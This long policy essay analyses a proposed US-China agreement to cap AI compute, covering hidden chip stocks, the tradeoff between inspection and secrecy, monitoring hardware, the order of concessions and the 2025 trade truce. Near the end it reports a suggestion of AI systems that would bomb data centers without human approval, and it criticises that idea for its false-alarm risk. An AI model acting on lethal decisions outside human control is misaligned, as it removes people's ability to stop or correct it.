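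The scenario itself uses a slightly lower figure. By the end of the deal's first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). Investigators cannot trace about 1 percent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners retired the chips. They find half of these chips with satellite images, then offer cash and amnesty to anyone who turns in the rest.

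One reader asked why a secret project would need over ten years to do about one year's work. An author answered that the scenario gives the project the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. So the secret project has 0.5 percent as much research compute as everyone else combined.

Gan's square-root rule offers a rough check on this answer. With 0.5 percent of the compute, the project would work at about 7 percent of an open race's initial speed. The race would also accelerate as companies added chips, so the project would need about 20 years to match one year of it. With 1.5 percent of the world's chips, or 3 million, it would need about eight years. Both figures treat the open race as a single effort. If the leading company had only a fifth of the research compute, the secret project would match a year of that company's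 work in about nine years with the smaller stock of chips and four with the larger. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible for the stock in the scenario but optimistic for some larger ones.

The secret stock could well be larger than the scenario assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute and more than the scenario's secret project has. Many of those chips are probably in commercial data centers that inspectors could find. But Kokotajlo points out that Beijing may not know where they all are, so it is hard to be confident that a search would leave as few hidden as the scenario assumes.

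A country would also have to keep the project hidden for years. *How to Catch a GPU* cites one analysis suggesting that investigators can detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, though the survey has little on facilities whose owners try to conceal them. A project with 500,000 H100 equivalents would need more than 50 sites to stay below that size, and training one model across so many sites would be slow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance that spies would expose a secret project at over 70 percent. The commenter also thought that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a decade-long project would have to replace all its chips while inspectors watched the factories.

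Other readers worried more about algorithms, and one thought researchers would probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Alexander accepts that agreements that don't rely on trust would become impossible once a few scattered supercomputers could train a dangerous model. He expects this to take decades, but one discovery could make it happen sooner, and Plan A would let a secret project read most of the world's research.

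Plan A proposes to reduce this risk by discouraging better algorithms and having countries improve their AI mainly by adding chips. A hidden stock of chips then becomes a smaller share of the world's compute each year. In Gan's model, however, the same growth shortens the response window, because a country that deceived inspectors and secretly used its declared data centers to advance its AI would have more chips to use.

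## Whether inspection gives away too much

Stricter inspections lower the chance of undetected cheating, but they also give the inspecting country information it could use against its host. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive for everyone in them, so rivals should often prefer a deal. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for the lack of deals, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked. They ask why states refuse to be that open.

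In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, monitoring deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the effort. S is how much better off the two sides together are with the deal than if it collapses. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment. A cheater who succeeds also loses the deal, because the other side soon learns of the weapon.

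Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 28 percent of efforts, rising to 69 percent if the chance is 20 percent. Faster AI research would raise the required openness in the same way.

The host can safely allow only so much inspection. Beyond some point, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If that point came when monitoring could catch 50 percent of efforts, a deal would be possible in the first case and impossible in the second. If monitoring revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm, as they can in AI.

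In the starkest historical case, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had concealed the weapons programs and that also protected his life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

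The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty found a way to limit what inspections revealed. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

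Coe and Vaynman chose only a few arms races to study, though these account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their cases show that the tradeoff can block a deal, but not how often it does. AI may also make the tradeoff worse, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while a spy who learned the layout of a missile factory still had no missiles.

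### What inspectors need and what hosts want to hide

To check a cap on training scale, inspectors need to know how many chips a country has, whether the chips are training models or serving customers, and how many calculations each training run used. They don't need the model's weights, the company's training methods or its customers' data, but these are in the same buildings as the chips, sometimes alongside military work.

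*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. An inspector who studied how a data center connects and uses its chips could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. Even a site's address can be sensitive. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a treaty that keeps a weapon off military bases. The host has to disclose where the bases are, which makes them possible targets in a later war. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

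Better technology can make these leaks worse. A series of simple totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the totals and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley expects hosts who fear this to share less, which would leave the other side with more doubt and lead it to demand more access. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means a host can check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

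The rule also affects how much inspectors must see. Coe and Vaynman note that producing nuclear material requires a few large plants, while a state could quickly turn the material into weapons at many military bases. A cap on very large training runs resembles a ban on producing the material, and a ban on AI research resembles a ban on turning it into weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind two major models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have to watch researchers and read their code, which is much of what companies most want to hide.

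### From satellites to sealed computers

Satellite images and power data require the least cooperation. They show where a large data center is, when it expands and roughly how much electricity it can use, so analysts can estimate how many chips it holds. They reveal little that a capable intelligence service would not already know, and they are available today. Scher notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START authorized this kind of monitoring and forbade countries to interfere with it. But a data center looks the same from above whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues consider these methods useful for tracking a country's investment in computing but of limited use for checking what its computers do. They also assume that developers will learn to train one model across many small sites, which would be harder to spot.

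Chip records give a more exact count. Chipmakers and buyers would report where each chip went, and inspectors could compare the reports with the output of the few factories that make advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, where it is, and how it is split between training and inference among the facts that states could verify now or soon. The records would reveal the size and weak points of a country's chip supply, perhaps including military purchases, but nothing about the models. A partial system could start quickly, but a complete one would need China's records of Chinese-made chips and would still miss smuggled chips.

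Interviews can uncover a project that no company declared. They need little equipment, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. An American program for reporting financial crimes pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it helps collect, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and expects whistleblowing and intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. Outsiders discovered most of Iraq's biological weapons program only after Saddam's son-in-law defected, which supports this view.

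Interviews are also hard to confine to one subject. An engineer may give away a training method while answering a question about chips, whereas a sensor measures only what it was built to measure. An official from the engineer's country could sit in, as Scher proposes, but an engineer who fears that government would then be less likely to tell the truth. Baker and colleagues add that interviews may fail if accomplices can lie without being caught, and that the success of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

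Inspectors can use sealed devices inside a data center to check what people report. With power sensors, they can estimate how much computing a site has done and compare that total with the workloads its owner declared. The readings also reveal when the site is busy. Network taps record the data that chips exchange, which gives inspectors much more detail about the workload, but a raw copy could contain model weights and customers' messages.

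*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving inspectors only fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data center. Taps on this traffic compute each fingerprint as a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes and that nobody can practically turn back into the data. The owner keeps the original data, but inspectors can later pick a fingerprint and require the owner to submit the matching data for a private check.

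Inspectors would not have to check every workload. If they examined one in every 1,000 at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of examining at least one from a forbidden project that involved 3,000 workloads. If the project needed only 100, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a long project than a short one.

The taps are not ready for this job. Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers must still work out how to tap the fast optical links between chips and whether factories could make enough of the equipment. Cankaya wants pilot projects, starting with a data center that only runs finished models. Baker and colleagues think that engineers could add taps to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

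Someone still has to examine the data behind the fingerprints, which is the most intrusive step. In the mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose, computers that both countries trust could rerun part of a workload and report only an agreed answer, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. This could check compliance with almost any rule about a declared workload. Inspectors would learn nothing else if the computers were secure, but a single security failure could expose weights, code and customers' data together.

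In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that either country could trust an advanced chip made by the other, even after inspecting it. The proposed system would therefore repeat security-critical calculations on different processors and compare the results. The examination would take place in an isolated room at the host's site, and confidential data would never leave, even encrypted. Guards and sensors would monitor for tampering.

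A faulty chip could also produce the same mismatch as cheating. Cankaya wants the two countries to agree beforehand on steps for investigating a mismatch, each of which would disclose more. A false alarm could therefore expose some of an honest host's secrets.

Scher suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs, but inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Security features built into AI chips might eventually reveal the most about how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues warn that each country would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and that owners might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

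### Cheap on paper, unfinished in practice

Monitoring would probably cost little compared with the data centers themselves. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that, after an initial outlay in the single-digit billions, monitoring would cost 0.1 to 1 percent as much as each new data center. Even if all of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 went to new data centers, monitoring them would cost at most $6.5 billion beyond that outlay. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, a target that Plan A's estimate would roughly meet.

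But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment describes core work on physical inspections, protection against leaks, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as "not started or not on track". The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Scott Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years seems safer for devices that must withstand attacks by a rival state. The Pentagon and the Chinese military might take much longer than an engineer to accept a working prototype.

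Friedman also objects to calling such a system "trustless". Each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, trust the people who judge the evidence, and trust the other country not to use inspections for spying.

### Whether equal access is fair

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley says that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

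Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether each country should accept the same number of inspections. Suppose the United States has 100 data centers and China has ten of the same size, reflecting the roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. Suppose also that one site in each country is breaking the rules and that inspectors choose sites at random.

| Terms | Visits to American sites | Visits to Chinese sites | Chance that Chinese inspectors visit the American violator | Chance that American inspectors visit the Chinese violator |
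|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 5 | 5 | 5% | 50% |
| In proportion to compute | 50 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Only China admits inspectors | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Only the United States admits inspectors | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Giving each country the same number of inspections would favor the United States, because China would expose half its sites and see only one in twenty American ones. Inspections in proportion to compute would give each country the same chance of visiting a site where the other was breaking the agreement. American companies would then host ten times as many visits as Chinese companies, but they might not lose ten times as many secrets, since a company's sites may share a design and software.

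Even proportional inspections would leave China less protected. One American data center in this example has a tenth as much computing power as all of China, so a breach that is small relative to the American total could matter a great deal to China. Beijing could reasonably ask inspectors to look for smaller violations, as a share of each country's total, in the United States than in China.

China's secrecy may give it more to fear from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and whose military runs the relevant sites, because inspectors would see more that the state had kept hidden. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted. American inspectors in Guizhou might likewise learn more than Chinese inspectors would in Virginia.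 But American companies have more valuable model weights and methods to lose, so each country could sincerely believe that equal access would hurt it more.

Inspections would expose fewer military secrets if both countries kept AI data centers away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Negotiators could also exempt military sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, and Coe and Vaynman think full access might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept. An AI agreement with the same exemption would be easier to sign, but each country could hide a forbidden project at a site that inspectors had no right to enter.

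One-sided access has worked technically. After the First World War, British and French officials believed that intrusive supervision in Germany could verify its disarmament. But Germany had lost the war, and Beijing would want something in return for accepting similar inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a payment that only moves value from one country to the other can't make a deal work if inspections reveal too much, because it creates no new gains from keeping the deal. A concession that benefited China more than it hurt the United States could help. But it would not stop American agencies from using what the inspectors learned, and Chinese scholars already object to checks that Washington designs alone.

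Monitoring only American sites would give Washington no assurance about China. Inspections in proportion to compute are probably the fairest of these arrangements to start from, since neither country would have a much worse chance of detecting the other's violations.

A neutral inspectorate could reduce what each country learns about the other. It would see everything but report only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep the CIA out.

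### Privacy and state access to AI traffic

Inspection could also compromise AI customers' privacy. A LessWrong critic, who asked whether *AI 2040* is actually a deal, objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to readable AI traffic. In the scenario, nearly every business and political campaign relies on AI, so the critic compares this access to letting the government open every file on a person's computer.

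Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which AI companies would not store customers' conversations. The critic says the full guarantee would apply to at most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee would cover up to 100 million more, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. At those limits, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the computing power. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't protect their privacy by running one themselves. The critic adds that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the agreement.

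Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives, except possibly a complete shutdown of AI development. Plan A would make abuses harder by spreading frontier AI among more companies and countries and letting the public see how companies trained it. He said the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more of the traffic under zero data retention. He accepted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the other plans had the same weakness.

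Another reader argued that the US government could already, in theory, monitor conversations with models on large companies' servers. Someone answered that officials now need a good reason to demand records, or must lie about having one, while Plan A would give them access through the hardware. This difference matters because a company that receives a demand can challenge it in court.

Kokotajlo's reply defends Plan A fairly against other futures, but it doesn't show that inspectors need readable traffic. Under Cankaya's design, they would receive fingerprints and approved answers while the conversations stayed with the company. That might be enough to enforce a cap on training. A ban on using AI for certain purposes would be harder to reconcile with privacy, because some system would have to examine what people asked and what the model answered.

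Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to operations with thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement that used the monitoring equipment. The size limit would spare most universities and small companies, but inspectors would still monitor the large data centers where the most popular chatbots run.

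## In what order concessions and inspections should come

Whichever country delivers first can be cheated, so each wants the other to start. If Washington delivered a year's supply of chips in January and Beijing had promised to admit inspectors in June, Beijing could take the chips and then find reasons to delay the inspectors. If the inspections came first, Washington could learn where China's data centers are and then announce that Congress would not allow the sales.

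Splitting the exchange into small parts reduces the risk that China will take a concession and then refuse inspections. In a hypothetical example, a year of rented computing power is worth 12 points to China, and a year of inspections is a loss of 8. If the United States provides the whole year's computing power in advance, China gains 12 points by refusing inspections and only 4 by allowing them. If the United States provides it month by month and stops after a refusal, China gains 1 point by refusing in the first month and 4 by cooperating all year.

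Trading monthly deliveries of computing power for inspections works less well near the end of a deal. With two months left, cooperating is worth about 0.7 to China, while taking one more month of computing power and refusing the inspectors is worth 1. American officials who expected China to do this would stop deliveries early, which would give China a reason to refuse inspectors even earlier. The countries can avoid this by setting no final date and renewing the deal at short intervals.

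### What a country can take back

Small installments help only if the giver can stop them, and the possible concessions differ a great deal in what the recipient keeps afterwards.

| Concession | What the giver can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Later sales | The chips, until they wear out |
| Chips with renewable licenses | Renewals | Any chips whose locks it has broken |
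| Rented computing power | Access, at any time | Models it has already trained |
| Parts and servicing for chipmaking machines | Later deliveries and repairs | The machines, and chips already made |
| Safety methods | Later lessons | Everything its engineers have learned |
| Inspection rights | Later visits | What its inspectors have seen |

Rented computing is among the easiest concessions to withdraw, but a developer could finish a training run before losing access. The length of the license and the number of chips limit how large that run can be. An H200 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 10,000 of them could do about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. That is roughly 30 times the training limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. A license meant as a small first step would have to cover fewer chips, or the lessor would have to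 check what the customer was training.

Inspection rights are also only partly reversible. China could expel American inspectors, but they would still know the layout of any data center they had visited. So a country that admits inspectors in return for rented computing may be giving up something more permanent than what it gets.

### Three proposed sequences

In an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues describe six stages leading to their proposed halt, a path they call hypothetical and do not recommend. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching verification. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports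 on the capabilities, hardware and data center locations of their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would not negotiate a cap on training or test ways to check it until the third stage. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth, and the last two cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely.

This sequence sensibly puts information before limits, so a country can check a rival's chip count before it has to rely on that count. But the stages have no dates, and no test that each must pass before the next begins. They also don't include any easing of chip controls, so Beijing would have to find the halt itself worth the inspections.

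Friedman proposes a more gradual path, beginning with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country could reverse. A third party would settle disputes, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give notice. Both countries would also pass domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. He treats Plan A as a distant endpoint that governments might reach if the earlier steps worked.

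Plan A moves much faster and would put nearly all chips under audit within about three years. There is good reason to hurry, because a country could run a secret project on any large group of chips that inspectors had not yet reached. Scott Alexander also argues in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest danger of going slowly is that the deal will collapse before anyone has used the time well.

The choice between Friedman's path and Plan A depends largely on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, which Kokotajlo considers as likely as not, two countries that spent two years comparing chip counts might never reach the cap. If the danger is decades away, Plan A would have both governments accept very intrusive inspections long before they needed to. Either way, the two governments would have to start by counting chips, so they could do that before choosing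 between the plans.

Kokotajlo has also considered having the United States regulate its own companies first and negotiate with China only if China then raced ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to a criticism by Richard Ngo, who thinks domestic concerns may shape AI policy more than the race with China does. The United States could, for example, require leading companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. Kokotajlo thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

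One side has to go first in any exchange, but a rule that Washington wanted anyway would avoid that problem. Washington could also repeal the rule at any time, though it could not recover the lost months. Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work, but he stresses that he has not studied the idea in detail. McGuire would probably object to giving up any of the American lead without getting something in return.

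### What the 2025 trade truce shows

The two countries have already traded suspensions of export controls. On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On October 9, China announced wider controls on rare earths, which also covered some foreign products containing Chinese materials. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, each country suspended its new measure for a year. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States was suspending its rule "in return for the suspension" of the Chinese one.

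Both suspensions have lasted more than a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until January 10, 2027. China extended its suspension to the same date, and did so on the same day as the United States, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

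An AI deal could copy the truce by having concessions expire unless officials renew them. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the suspended American rule returns automatically unless the Commerce Department acts. Dissatisfied officials can therefore let the concession lapse, which is easier than announcing a punishment and probably less insulting to the other country.

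But the truce was an easy case. The American rule had been in force for only six weeks when Washington suspended it, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, so few companies had reorganized around it. The chip controls have been in place for four years, and Chinese chipmakers now depend on customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. A breach of the truce would also be obvious without inspectors, because companies would complain if they could not get their rare earths. A secret AI training run might not hurt anyone who would report it.

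Even so, the two governments seem to disagree about what they agreed. *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that they released no joint text and calls the status of China's earlier rare-earth controls, from April 2025, ambiguous. The Star's *Rare earth curbs, chip probes paused* (2025) reports that the White House said new general licenses would effectively remove those controls. But a newsletter, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), reports that exporters still need a separate license for each sale of seven rare earths, including two used in magnets for missiles and electric cars. If so, Washington believed it had obtained a concession that Beijing never fully gave.

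The legal documents do not settle such disputes, because the background section of the American extension does not mention rare earths and only politicians' statements link the two measures. A suspension can also be a smaller concession than it appears. China extended the suspension of its export ban on 16 American entities by two months, but its exporters must still apply to the Commerce Ministry to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Officials in either country could keep a suspension formally in force while processing the licenses slowly.

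Parts of the truce also expire on different dates. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States runs until January 27, 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). If the rest of the truce lapsed on January 10, the ban would stay suspended for another 17 days unless China ended the suspension early.

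The truce also does not stop either country from adding new restrictions. On the day it was extended, Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). Ten days later, the US rule on renting chips abroad took effect. An AI deal would need a joint text, matching dates, deadlines for deciding on licenses, and a promise to give notice before imposing new controls on the goods it covers.

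### An illustrative three-stage package

The package below is invented, but most of its parts come from the proposals and the truce. It starts with concessions that are easy to withdraw and leaves the riskiest ones until inspectors have had some practice.

| Stage | What inspectors check | What each country releases | What suspends the releases | What each has lost if the other stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
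| Counting, for at least six months | Lists of sites and chips, and notices of large training runs, against satellite images, power data and sales records | US: 90-day licenses for Chinese companies to rent 2,000 H200s abroad. China: 90-day rare-earth licenses | An error above 5 percent that the country cannot explain within 30 days | US: up to 90 days of rented computing. China: up to 90 days of rare-earth exports. Both: secrecy about their sites |
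| Visits, for at least two years | A cap on training at declared sites, with power sensors and visits in proportion to each country's compute | US: parts and servicing for chipmaking machines China already owns, each quarter. China: quarterly rare-earth licenses | A refused visit or a training run above the cap | US: a quarter's parts. China: a quarter's rare-earth exports. Both: what inspectors saw, and progress given up under the cap |
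| Search, renewed every year | Undeclared sites, using complete chip records, staff interviews and short-notice inspections | US: small batches of Blackwell chips with renewable locks, for inspected sites only. China: yearly rare-earth licenses | A hidden site or a refused inspection | US: control of any chips whose locks China has broken. China: money spent on chips that stop working. Both: secrets exposed by the search |

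The counting stage would not make either country much safer, because neither would have to limit its AI, so the releases are small. Running 2,000 H200s for a full 90 days would allow about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than the limit Scher and colleagues want but far less than the newest frontier models use. Chinese companies would rent the chips abroad because their government has discouraged imports. Washington could use the licenses it already requires for large overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies.

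A reliable list of China's chips might give the United States much of what it wants, and American officials might then lose interest in supplying parts for China's factories. China could protect itself by declaring its sites in batches, with the most sensitive last, and by requiring Washington to issue the licenses tied to each batch before China declared the next. The United States could do the same with its own list.

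In the visits stage, the countries would begin to give up more, because the cap would slow their AI development. The American concession, servicing ASML's machines, would help Chinese chipmakers instead of competing with them, but Washington would need Dutch consent. A ban on publishing dangerous models could also start at this stage, since it would be fairly easy to monitor.

The search stage could not begin on a fixed date, because the verification equipment might not be ready after two years of visits even if both countries had fully complied. The agreement should treat that as a delay rather than a breach and extend the visits.

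The package excludes new lithography machines because China could keep using them if the deal collapsed. If China refused to accept the search stage without them, the United States could offer one machine at a time, with the manufacturer's engineers controlling the spare parts. That would be a serious risk, which the United States should take only after several years of successful inspections.

If either country quit, the concessions could stop at the next renewal, but the inspections should continue for longer. Otherwise both governments would lose the ability to inspect each other's data centers just when they had most reason to worry. The institute's draft would require 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chipmaking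 equipment. A country that left to race would be unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### What would hold the last stage together

By the search stage, losing a batch of chips might not deter a country that thought a secret advance could give it a decisive lead. Plan A therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could disable the other's new data centers.

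Kokotajlo described two ways for each country to deprive the other of its chips if the deal collapsed, and would use both. Each country's chips could need a regular code from the other country and stop working without it. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia while China built its own in Canada. Each country could then send troops to seize the other's sites if the deal collapsed, though he expects the staff to destroy the chips first. Seizing these sites would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers in Virginia.

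The purpose of destroying the new data centers is to undo the growth in computing power that Plan A allows, leaving the countries with roughly the chips they had before the deal. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses Plan A's figures to estimate that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute in 2033 as in 2030. He estimates that an intelligence explosion would then run about 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

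#### Whether anyone would use it

Davidson mainly doubts that a government would choose to act against a cheating rival. Under nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation keeps a country from attacking, but here it would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its data centers and try to win the race.

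China would also have particular reason to hesitate before destroying the new data centers. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps a reserve of older chips that the other cannot destroy, and the American reserve is ten times as large. An attack would therefore increase the American advantage from less than twice China's compute to ten times. The United States might also have copied its improved models to a safe place beforehand.

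Kokotajlo answers that countries are meant to lose a lot by destroying data centers. He does not want them to do it over a tariff, only to prevent something worse. If other governments thought an American plan was probably safe, they might let it go ahead, and he accepts that they could be wrong. But the world would still have had several slower years to study the danger. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestrained race. It is less reassuring about deterrence, because a cheater would try to make its project look probably safe.

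Kokotajlo expects each year of the deal to give the countries more reason to keep it, since they would have more to lose from a collapse. But they would have more to lose by carrying out the threat to destroy everything, too, which makes the threat harder to believe. Davidson notes that the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild, and by then these would be most of the physical economy.

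#### False alarms and seizure

If an intelligence explosion could finish in two weeks, a government would have only days to decide how to respond. Davidson suggests a possible remedy: highly reliable AI systems that would bomb data centers without human approval when they detected a violation. This would make the threat of an attack more believable, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm. It would also conflict with the principle Trump and Xi endorsed in November that humans should take part in military decisions.

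Friedman worries that vulnerable data centers would tempt countries to strike first, to seize them, or to destroy them because of a false alarm. Nuclear submarines can survive an attack, so their owners don't have to rush to use them. But a government that expected to lose its data centers within days would have a reason to use them immediately, perhaps for the training run the deal was meant to prevent.

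The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* adds that a country could use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain an advantage by destroying both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would destroy them on impulse. The codes would make this easier than seizing a site, because a leader would only have to stop sending them.

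Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centers, although both have interests of their own. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and that many would want the money, the access to AI and the influence. But part of that influence would come from the host's ability to disable the data centers, so the US and China would each depend on a third government not to do so. Davidson would also keep American forces away from American data centers abroad, and apply the same rule to other countries, so that a country that cheated could not defend its chips.

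#### Settling disputes before they reach that point

Plan A leaves smaller disputes to bargaining and ordinary pressure such as tariffs. In response, the LessWrong critic asked whether its authors were planning "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

Under the institute's draft, a country accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An accuser unsatisfied with the explanation could request an inspection. The executive council could then order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

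The timetable seems realistic for a dispute about a chip count, but the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. If it decided disputes by consensus, as it does amendments, the accused country could block any finding. The draft would also let a country act alone on "credible evidence" of a superintelligence project, including by sabotage or a military strike. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured response, but a government whose data center had been attacked might break that promise.

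Friedman's third-party settlement would avoid the tie. In the illustrative package, a panel of experts from both countries and several others could decide narrow questions of fact, such as whether a training run had exceeded the cap. A finding against China could cancel its next quarter's parts, and one against the United States could cancel its next quarter's rare earths. Neither government would have to choose between doing nothing and badly damaging its own economy. The panel would be much less useful for judging whether a new kind of AI was too dangerous to build, since its experts might be as divided as the governments.

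No panel could force a superpower to give up an advantage it considered decisive, so the countries would also need to limit how much either could gain from the deal's collapse. Davidson's proposal to hold back chips and let software improve would do this. If the approach went badly, governments could permit more chips later. If they instead let chips accumulate and then changed their minds, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

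Kokotajlo sees two advantages in having more chips. Developers could use safety methods that need ten times as much computing power, and they would have less reason to invent new kinds of AI that might defeat existing safeguards. But for two governments that distrust each other, a freeze on chips seems safer to begin with, because they could simply lift it later, while undoing a buildup would require each to trust the other to destroy chips.
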